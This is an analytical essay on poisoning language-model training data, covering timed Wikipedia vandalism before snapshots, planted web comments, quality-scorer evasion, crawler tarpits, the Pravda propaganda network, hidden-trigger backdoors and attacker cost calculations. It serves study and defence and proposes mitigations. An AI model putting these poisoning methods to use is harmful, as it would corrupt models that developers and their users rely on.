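Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. If the snapshot program copies an article before a volunteer repairs it, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

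The program that makes snapshots of Wikipedia copies articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. They calculated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and based the figure on the uncertainty in their timing estimates and 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed changes. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour.

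"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, but acknowledges that limits on editing and bans on abusive users would prevent anything on that scale. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit gets into the published snapshot, which is about one in 15. Of the 35 other language editions studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Rates across the 35 ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual corpora also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

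The value of such an edit depends on how heavily the developer weights Wikipedia. GPT-3 would have trained on a planted sentence three or four times, while Olmo 3's main training mixture might not have included it.

Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying any corrections trusted editors made in that time. They estimate that a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. They say they notified Wikipedia but don't mention any change to how it makes snapshots.

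### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of most corpora, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, a route open on many ordinary websites. They replaced real comments in stored copies of web pages with short texts and followed these texts through the filters used for Olmo 3.

1. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl.
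2. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
3. Of the pages that still contained an inserted comment, 5.5% passed all the filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let 28.8% through, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest.

Multiplying the three stages gives the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into the corpus:

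0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.13%, because it is a share of the documents left after filtering, while the 0.13% is a share of the pages before filtering. The 0.13% also assumes that someone comments on every page that has comments, which nobody could do.

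An attacker can see which pages have comments, so the last two stages are more informative. Together they imply that about one planted comment in 25 would reach the corpus if the crawler fetches the page. Other researchers have found that 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many into a corpus, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

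Posting is probably harder than these figures suggest. In a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% let people post without creating an account. If only those pages are open to an attacker, the 0.13% falls to about 0.03%. The team also couldn't see moderation queues or spam protection on the sites' servers. They successfully posted to test sites on their own computers but, for ethical reasons, didn't try real ones.

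The filters keep or discard whole pages, so a comment's chances depended mainly on the page around it. They kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted ones. The team also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived. This didn't significantly improve survival, probably because the comments had so little effect on the filters' decisions.

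Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they didn't work as a way to get text into the corpus. The team found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills when someone opens the page but Common Crawl's software does not. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose text doesn't become part of the page. Advertisers wrote none of the advertising text that did become part of the page.

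Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed nearly all the garbled text and 93% of the trigger phrases. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents. Rewriting therefore works much better against hidden triggers than against ordinary-looking propaganda, which it may make more readable.

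### What the planted comments did to models

To measure the effect on a model, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into web text and trained models of five sizes. They checked, on new questions, whether each model gave a higher probability to the answer favoring the promoted company or to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text favored the promoted company 52% to 55% of the time.

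The team then gave all the models instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations so that a model behaves like a chatbot. The tuning data contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the preference for the promoted company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens planted | 0.1% planted | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
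|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, instruction tuning removed 60% of the effect in the smallest model, 96% in the 709-million-parameter model and 86% in the largest. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the two or three points left in the largest model may be due to chance. Planted text without chat-style formatting worked about as well as text with it before tuning, but had no effect on the largest model after tuning.

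At the lower rate, the effect before tuning grew with model size, possibly because the larger models trained on more planted text. The team used about 40 training tokens per parameter for every model, so at 0.001%, the smallest model's training data included about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest model's about 520,000.

Even the lower rate would be hard to reach in a large corpus. In 5 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 50 million tokens, or about a million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. If one comment in 25 gets into the corpus, someone would have to post 25 million comments. Fewer would be enough if they were on pages that the developer repeats.

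These results suggest that comments could plausibly influence a newly pretrained model but would do little to change which company a finished chatbot favors. The largest model was very small by current standards, and the team compared probabilities instead of asking the tuned models for advice.

### Text that passes for high quality

A quality classifier can raise the weight of a text regardless of its source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested how well quality scores protect fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, with 1,900 ordinary ones, then used a quality-scoring model to discard the lowest-rated part.

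This worked well against openly harmful examples. Discarding 10% of the mixture removed 70 of the 100, and discarding 90% removed them all. After that, the models were about as safe as models trained on clean data. Poisoned examples that looked harmless were harder to remove. More than half remained when the scorer discarded 70% of the mixture, and between 12 and 39 remained when it discarded 90%.

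The team then optimized harmful examples to score well while keeping their effect. More than 90 of the 100 passed the strictest selection, and their share of the data rose from 5% to about 45% because the scorer discarded so many ordinary examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the models' answers rose from between 1.1 and 1.7 before fine-tuning to between 3.3 and 4.0 after it. The study didn't involve pretraining or false facts, but discarding most of a pretraining corpus would also increase the share of any planted text that scored well.

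Attackers don't always have to optimize anything. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI companies' crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Two others, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The team reproduced the filters behind three public text corpora and measured how much of each kind of text the filters kept.

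| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes (trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The filters worked on Iocaine, whose pages contain little besides titles and links. C4's filters also rejected most Nepenthes pages, which consist of plausible phrases that make no sense together. Another tarpit, built by a blogger, served the same few pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates eliminated much of its output.

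A low number in the table doesn't always mean that a filter recognized bad text. DCLM's filters kept only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text, but they also kept only 0.2% of the genuine documentation it resembles. They were more likely to keep a Nepenthes page than an ordinary crawled page, perhaps partly because most of the crawled pages weren't in English. FineWeb's filters kept Poison Fountain's text about 40 times as often as the genuine documentation. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text failed a formatting rule unrelated to accuracy.

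Code was even harder to separate from the ordinary kind. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes software, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code before filtering and still in 65.2% afterwards. This result applies only to code uploaded to a public repository, because StarCoder2's training data came from repositories rather than web pages.

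Learned classifiers were no better than fixed rules at assessing accuracy. The classifier used for DCLM passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. Trivial features could also affect whether text survived filtering. When the team rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and changed one detail of its formatting, the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters rose from 16.4% to 91.9%.

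Tiny amounts of this material have already reached public datasets. Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues also searched more than 443 million documents in the published FineWeb corpus and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from that site in the crawls they searched, so the measured pass rate of 3% predicts about one page in FineWeb. They didn't train any models on this material, and a single nonsensical page is very unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

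### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large, real campaign that may be aimed at language models. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes it as an effort to get Russian propaganda into chatbots' answers. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the full report (2025), a company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network's sites, about 150 of them aimed at 49 countries. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

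The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The network has very few readers, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The low readership is part of why the nonprofit suspected that the network was really aimed at AI models.

Even if Common Crawl fetched all 3.6 million of the network's articles, they would make up only about 0.001% of the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo's developers started with. Removing duplicates would probably reduce that share, since the network copies its material. But the network could supply most of the available text on a subject that almost nobody else writes about.

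The network also uses search engine optimization to make its articles easier to find, according to Viginum, the French agency that first identified it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a claim from one of these sites, the claim gets Wikipedia's weight.

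NewsGuard gives the network a trust score of 7.5 out of 100, so a developer who used its ratings could exclude the known sites. But the network keeps adding domains. New domains have no rating, so they would get the developer's default weight.

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Testers asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles.

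These numbers don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims, because a third of the questions were attempts to get a false answer. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caveat. NewsGuard didn't test similar false claims that the network hadn't spread, so the audit can't show how many of the errors the network caused.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Microsoft's Copilot. Only four of those 34 answers used the links to support a false claim.

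Almost all the citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that the network had covered and mainstream media hadn't. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, subjects with little reliable information available, explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. If manipulation had worked, they argue, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

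That argument is not convincing, because successful manipulation would produce the same pattern. Propaganda should have the most effect where it has the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose, for example by inventing a story that no reliable outlet would have reason to cover. Their results do suggest that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects, although 13 questions are too few to be sure.

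Later studies also got very different results, depending partly on the questions used. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier audits suggested. This was true of questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, and even more so of general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier, higher estimates mainly to small samples.

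### Live search or training

Most of these audits tested chatbots that can search the web while answering, so a chatbot could repeat a false claim it had just found in a search, even if the claim had no effect on its training. In the NewsGuard audit, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before the results came out. It almost certainly found the article through search, since two weeks is too short to train and release a model.

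Differences between languages also suggest that search matters more. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. A citation doesn't mean that the assistant endorsed the source. The paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

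Most evidence so far that the Pravda network affects chatbots is about search, where source weights in a pretraining corpus make no direct difference. The network could still have affected training, but an audit that counts links would miss this because a model can learn a claim without citing its source.

Researchers could test for an effect on training by turning off search and comparing models whose training data ends before a false claim first appeared with models whose data ends after. If only the later models repeated the claim, and reliable sources hadn't also reported it, training would be the likely explanation. Researchers could also count the network's articles in open corpora, as Zhang and colleagues did for Nepenthes, to see how many got through the filters.

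## How weighting changes the effect of poisoned text

Source weights affect how often a model trains on a planted document and on documents that contradict it. If the planted documents teach a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears, their number seems to matter much more than their share of the corpus. If they teach a false belief, their share of the text about that subject matters too, because the model also learns from the true text.

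### Why the number of documents can matter more than their share

The main evidence on triggers comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, usually on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus.

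Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

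Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training tokens, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a half-trained model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the new training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, where the trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

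They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing in the clean text contradicts what the model learns about it.

Clean text can even strengthen a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of that model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts had other names or none, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

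The ordinary lists apparently helped the model learn that the name made the difference. The experiment shows that a low share of poisoned text doesn't by itself make a model safe. But the ordinary lists had to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated text weakened the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a bigger web corpus is easier to poison.

These results don't show that 250 documents can teach a model a false claim, because producing random tokens after a meaningless phrase contradicts nothing the model has learned elsewhere. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their triggers survive realistic chatbot training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. Their longest run had about one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a run of 5 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 20 billion tokens apart on average, which could give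 the model much more time to forget them.

### Why false beliefs are different

Forgetting is one reason a fact's share of the training data may matter. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into the training data of partly trained models. Each time a model encountered a fact, the probability it gave to the right completion jumped, then gradually fell. They infer that a model never learns a fact if the gaps between encounters are too long. These gaps get longer if the corpus grows while the number of documents containing the fact stays the same.

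*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) also describes abrupt shifts in what a model learns as the proportions of its training mixture change. Both results concern facts in general, including ones that no other text contradicts. A poisoner who wants to replace a well-known fact also has to overcome the text that states it correctly.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted beliefs survive chatbot training. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. Those 100 million tokens were more than 200 times as much text as the 250 documents in the trigger experiment. The planted text consisted of conversations that took one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP printers over Epson, and 50 factual comparisons, such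 as Mont Blanc over Everest as the tallest mountain.

After chatbot training, the team asked new questions about the same pairs and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The poisoned models consistently favored the planted side more than unpoisoned models did. One model with 7 billion parameters answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The team tried smaller shares of poisoned text only with a gibberish trigger, which still worked at 0.001%, so the experiment doesn't show how little text could change a belief.

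The effect may not always last. In the experiment with planted comments, instruction tuning removed most of the preference that the same dose had produced in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their planted text as conversations, which may have helped its effect last through instruction tuning.

They consider a dose of 0.1% realistic because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the models they copied. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of that corpus. The poisoned share depends heavily on the weight Wikipedia gets. In the Olmo 3 data that Graf and colleagues studied, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, so the same edits would affect about 0.004% of documents.

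In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues at New York University found an effect at a much lower dose, after replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information, but the 4.8% increase is the better measure of the effect because a clean model also gets some answers wrong. Standard medical benchmarks didn't detect the poisoning, according to NYU Langone.

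Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, because they assumed that a corpus 20 times as large needs 20 times as many articles. If false beliefs behaved like triggers, the original 2,000 would be enough. Testing this would require planting the same articles in corpora of different sizes.

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals suggests that competition from true statements may strongly affect whether a model learns a false one. For the two smallest models, they left 465 true statements about each country's capital in the training text and added either 500 or 1,000 false ones. With 500, true and false statements were almost equally common, and each model favored the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both models always favored it. Because the number of false statements and their share rose together,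 the experiment can't separate their effects. The false statements also made up about 21% of the training text at the lower dose and 35% at the higher one, far more than anyone could achieve on the web.

The effect on decisions was harder to predict from the dose. In the guessing game, false training raised picks of the planted capital by at most 14.4 percentage points over the truthfully trained copies, but it lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma 2, for example, led to the right city 88% of the time after truthful training and 62% after poisoning. Picks of the planted capital rose by only 10 points, so most of the additional mistakes involved cities that the false statements hadn't named as that country's capital. An audit that counted only repetitions of the planted claim would have missed these mistakes.

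The bushfire posts had a strong effect at a lower dose. In a follow-up with rewritten posts, models claimed there had been arson arrests in 58% to 67% of answers when the posts used the misleading wording, and never when the posts described the charges correctly. Using a quarter as many of the original posts may have made little difference. The one model trained that way made the claim in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 for its full-dose counterpart.

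Adding documents also had diminishing returns in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where the belief rate was 8% with one training document per false fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. *Believe It or Not* used 40,000 documents for each fact, and even then the models' belief in the most obviously false claims was fragile. There is no equivalent of the 250-document figure for beliefs, because the number of documents needed depends on how plausible the claim is and how much true text it competes with.

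### Turning documents into exposures

In the opening example, the developer trains the model four times on the favored reference works and an average of 0.22 times on each ordinary page. Multiplying the number of planted documents by the rate for their source gives the expected number of exposures.

| Where the planted documents are | Expected exposures per document | Documents for 250 exposures |
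|---|---|---|
| Any source, with equal weights | 0.30 | 833 |
| Favored sources, after weighting | 4 | 63 |
| Ordinary web, after weighting | 0.22 | about 1,100 |

Weighting cuts the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs in the favored group by 92%, but raises the number needed on the ordinary web by only a third.

The developer samples ordinary pages at random, so 1,100 planted documents might produce 230 exposures or 270. A poisoner who wanted to be 95% sure of at least 250 would need to plant about 1,220. Documents in the favored group require no such margin because each one gets exactly four exposures.

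This calculation assumes that training four times on one document has the same effect as training once on each of four documents. Chang and colleagues tested a similar comparison by showing a model each invented passage ten times, either verbatim or reworded each time. The verbatim copies had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end the effects were about the same.

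The diminishing returns Chai and Xiong measured are less relevant here because they concern how well a model predicts new text, not whether it remembers a planted claim. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that repeated poison can work. They taught small models secret responses by scattering a few dozen specially designed texts for each response, including duplicates, through the corpus. They didn't compare the duplicates with the same number of new texts.

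Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the attack. If source weighting repeats a document four times during training, the model gets four updates from it, far apart, so the repetition shouldn't make each copy less effective in this way.

Repetition is probably less effective for beliefs than for triggers. *Believe It or Not* reports that variety among the documents was a key reason models applied a planted belief in new situations, and four passes over one article add no variety. If each repeat had half the effect of a new document, four passes would count as 2.5 exposures, and an attacker would need 100 documents in the favored group instead of 63. Even if repeats had no effect, 250 documents there would have the same effect as 1,100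 on the ordinary web.

The developer repeats favored sources after deduplication, which also repeats any planted documents that remain in them. A poisoner can't easily get the same benefit by posting copies, because deduplication removes most of them.

### The cost of each exposure

Whether weighting helps or hurts a poisoner depends on how much harder the favored sources are to enter. Let c be the cost of one attempt to plant a document, q the chance that the attempt gets it into the corpus, and r the expected number of exposures once it is there. Then

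cost per exposure = c/(q · r)

c/q is the cost of getting one document into the corpus. After weighting, r is about 18 times as high in the favored group as on the ordinary web, so a poisoner does better to target the favored group if getting a document in costs less than about 18 times as much there.

The developer's break-even point is lower. Before weighting, every document got 0.30 exposures, so the poisoner would have used the ordinary web, where documents are cheaper to place. Weighting makes the attack cheaper if a favored document costs less than about 13 times (4/0.30) as much as an ordinary one. Between 13 and 18 times, the poisoner switches to the favored group but pays more than before weighting.

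Suppose it costs $1 to get a document into the corpus through the ordinary web. Then 250 exposures would cost $833 before weighting and about $1,114 after. The cost of using the other route after weighting would depend on how much it costs to get a document in that way.

| Cost of one favored document | 250 exposures through favored sources | Cheapest route compared with $833 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $126 | 85% cheaper |
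| $10 | $630 | 24% cheaper |
| $15 | $945 | 13% more expensive |
| $25 | $1,575 | 34% more expensive, using the ordinary web |

These weights can raise the poisoner's cost by at most a third, however well the favored sources are protected, because the poisoner can always use the ordinary web instead. If it is easy to get poisoned text into the favored sources, the weights can make the attack up to 13 times cheaper. A developer who wanted more protection would have to reduce the weight of ordinary pages further, and would lose some of the rare knowledge they contain.

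Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed Wikipedia edits survive, and Graf and colleagues measured a survival rate of about one in 25 for comments. As a rough comparison, 250 exposures would take about 970 edits if Wikipedia were in the favored group and each surviving edit counted as one document, or about 28,000 comments on the ordinary web. Under those assumptions, edits would be the better choice unless each one took more than about 29 times as much money or effort as a comment.

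With equal weights, that figure would be only 1.6. But 970 malicious edits would attract attention, and Wikipedia's editors would probably block the accounts long before the last one. Each successive edit would then take more effort, which a single average survival rate doesn't capture.

For other favored sources, the cost per document falls as the attack grows. Someone who buys a lapsed domain pays once and can then publish as many pages as the developer's filters will accept. If additional pages cost almost nothing and the domain keeps its favored status, the purchase is worthwhile at any price below $1,114 in the example. For an attack that needs 2,500 exposures, the limit is $11,140. Taking over a trusted source is therefore more attractive for attacks that need large doses, and false beliefs probably need larger doses than triggers do.

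Weighting gives more protection against false claims when reliable sources have covered the subject. Suppose 200 documents in favored sources and 2,000 on the ordinary web state a fact correctly. With equal weights, a poisoner would need 2,200 false documents to give the false version as many exposures as the true one. After weighting, the true version gets 800 exposures from the favored sources and about 450 from the ordinary web. The poisoner would then need about 5,560 false documents on the ordinary web, or about 312 in favored sources, to match the total.

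An attack through ordinary sources now costs two and a half times as much as before. An attack through favored sources costs less than the original attack only if each document there costs less than seven times as much as an ordinary one. For a trigger, the limit is 13 times. Showing a model the false version of a fact as often as the true one might not be enough to replace a fact it has already learned, because it starts out more likely to give the true version.

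Weighting gives no such protection if all the correct documents are on the ordinary web. If there are 2,000 of them, a poisoner would need 2,000 false documents on the ordinary web, the same as before weighting, but only about 112 in favored sources.

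## Who sets the scores and whose content they favour

Reliability scores can bias a model even if nobody plants text or fakes a link. Whoever sets them, whether a government, an AI company, a rating firm or a group of volunteer editors, has to decide what counts as reliable, who judges it, and which sites and languages to cover. Each of these choices gives some publishers more influence than others.

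Suppose large and small publishers are equally accurate, but 60% of the large ones and only 30% of the small ones have both a corrections page and named editors. If a developer raises the weight of sites with both from 1 to 4, the average weight is 2.8 for large publishers and 1.9 for small ones. On average, a page from a large publisher then counts about 47% more than one from a small publisher, although it is no more likely to be true.

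Raters also influence scores by choosing what to check. Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, counts an outlet's failed fact checks. If two outlets make the same number of errors but fact-checkers examine one twice as often, that outlet will probably fail about twice as many checks.

The choice of seed sites has a similar effect in trust propagation, because seeds from one political cluster pass most of their trust to other sites in that cluster. If nobody rates the sites in a language, its best newspaper and its worst propaganda site both get the default weight.

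### The social tilt of quality filters

Quality classifiers can favor some groups of people even when nobody rates the sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 quality filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter favored papers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't correspond to how factual a news source was.

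Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe* (2024). They used creators' descriptions from 10.3 million websites to see whose pages ten filters removed. Some quality classifiers acted mainly as topic filters, and some filters meant to keep English text failed to recognise English pages from certain parts of the world.

Developers have since trained classifiers on different kinds of text, so these results don't show which groups a current filter favors. More recently, Ostendorff found that a classifier trained on English text scores hosts in other languages very differently, so a single cutoff for all languages could produce an arbitrary mixture. Running the school newspapers through a current classifier would be an easy way to find out whether the older bias remains.

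### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard (2023) offered its ratings to AI companies under the slogan "Training Machines with Trust Data". It suggested using them in supervised learning, which usually comes after pretraining, and showing them to users next to the sources a chatbot cites.

Critics feared that the opinions of one company, NewsGuard, would end up in widely used models. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* sets out their case, but it doesn't identify any model trained on NewsGuard's ratings of American outlets. In 2026 the company's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the publication that "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites". He said the AI industry had used only a subset about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft said they don't train models on NewsGuard's data,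 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond.

Critics point out that NewsGuard gives *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party runs, 44.5 out of 100 and the conservative American outlet Newsmax 20. Nearly all of this gap comes from NewsGuard's 22-point test for false or seriously misleading content, which *China Daily* passes and Newsmax fails. If *China Daily* had also failed, it would have scored 22.5.

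NewsGuard treats a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski acknowledged that *China Daily* may publish false claims that nobody can disprove because of China's control over information. A government that hides evidence can therefore protect its own newspaper's score. This is the critics' best point, but it applies to any rater that requires evidence, and Skibinski argues that guessing would be worse.

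*China Daily* and Newsmax both score below NewsGuard's cutoff of 60, so a developer who favored only sites above it would treat them alike. If the developer instead weighted sites in proportion to their scores, *China Daily* would count more than twice as much as Newsmax.

The Free Beacon also found that 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers had donated to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and 6 had donated to Republicans. It noted that the company received a $750,000 Pentagon contract in 2021 and later sold audits to help AI companies meet commitments they had made to the Biden White House. These facts are a reason to check for bias, but they don't show that any rating is wrong.

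NewsGuard's best reply is that many conservative outlets score well. Fox News scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC, and Fox News and the *New York Post* score well above *China Daily*. The company has also faced complaints from the left. According to a petition by NewsGuard (2026), the left-wing site Consortium News sued it for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the case.

Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research center in Vienna, described a study of NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. The researchers concluded that NewsGuard was unlikely to have an inherent bias against conservative sources, either in which sites it rates or in how it rates them. They checked sources by hand in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that the database included almost all news sites with substantial traffic. They attributed the low scores of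 right-leaning American sources to the many small partisan sites that lack professional editorial practices.

This is good evidence against the charge that NewsGuard singles out conservative sites, but it doesn't show that the criteria, which mostly concern editorial practice, are neutral. The Free Beacon loses 20 points, 12.5 because NewsGuard says it doesn't disclose a conservative perspective and 7.5 because it names its owner only on its terms-of-service page.

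The researchers also point to NewsGuard's agreement with other raters, but the raters could share a bias. A stronger test would have a politically mixed panel check randomly chosen claims from left- and right-leaning sites without knowing which site each claim came from.

### Regulators and the courts

US regulators took up the complaint of bias. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who later became chair of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The same month Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that the company had led advertising boycotts that might break antitrust law. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and journalistic work, and the names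 of its employees since 2018.

NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026, arguing that it was retaliating against NewsGuard for protected speech (Bloomberg Government, *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts*, 2026). The FTC replied that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation (Foretek, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*, 2026). In March, the FTC refused to quash its demand for information (Perlman, *FTC Won't Quash NewsGuard Subpoena*, 2026).

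The FTC dropped the demand in April, after settling with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. Under the settlement, these groups can't direct advertisers' money according to a news outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC had already imposed similar conditions on another group, Omnicom, when it approved a merger.

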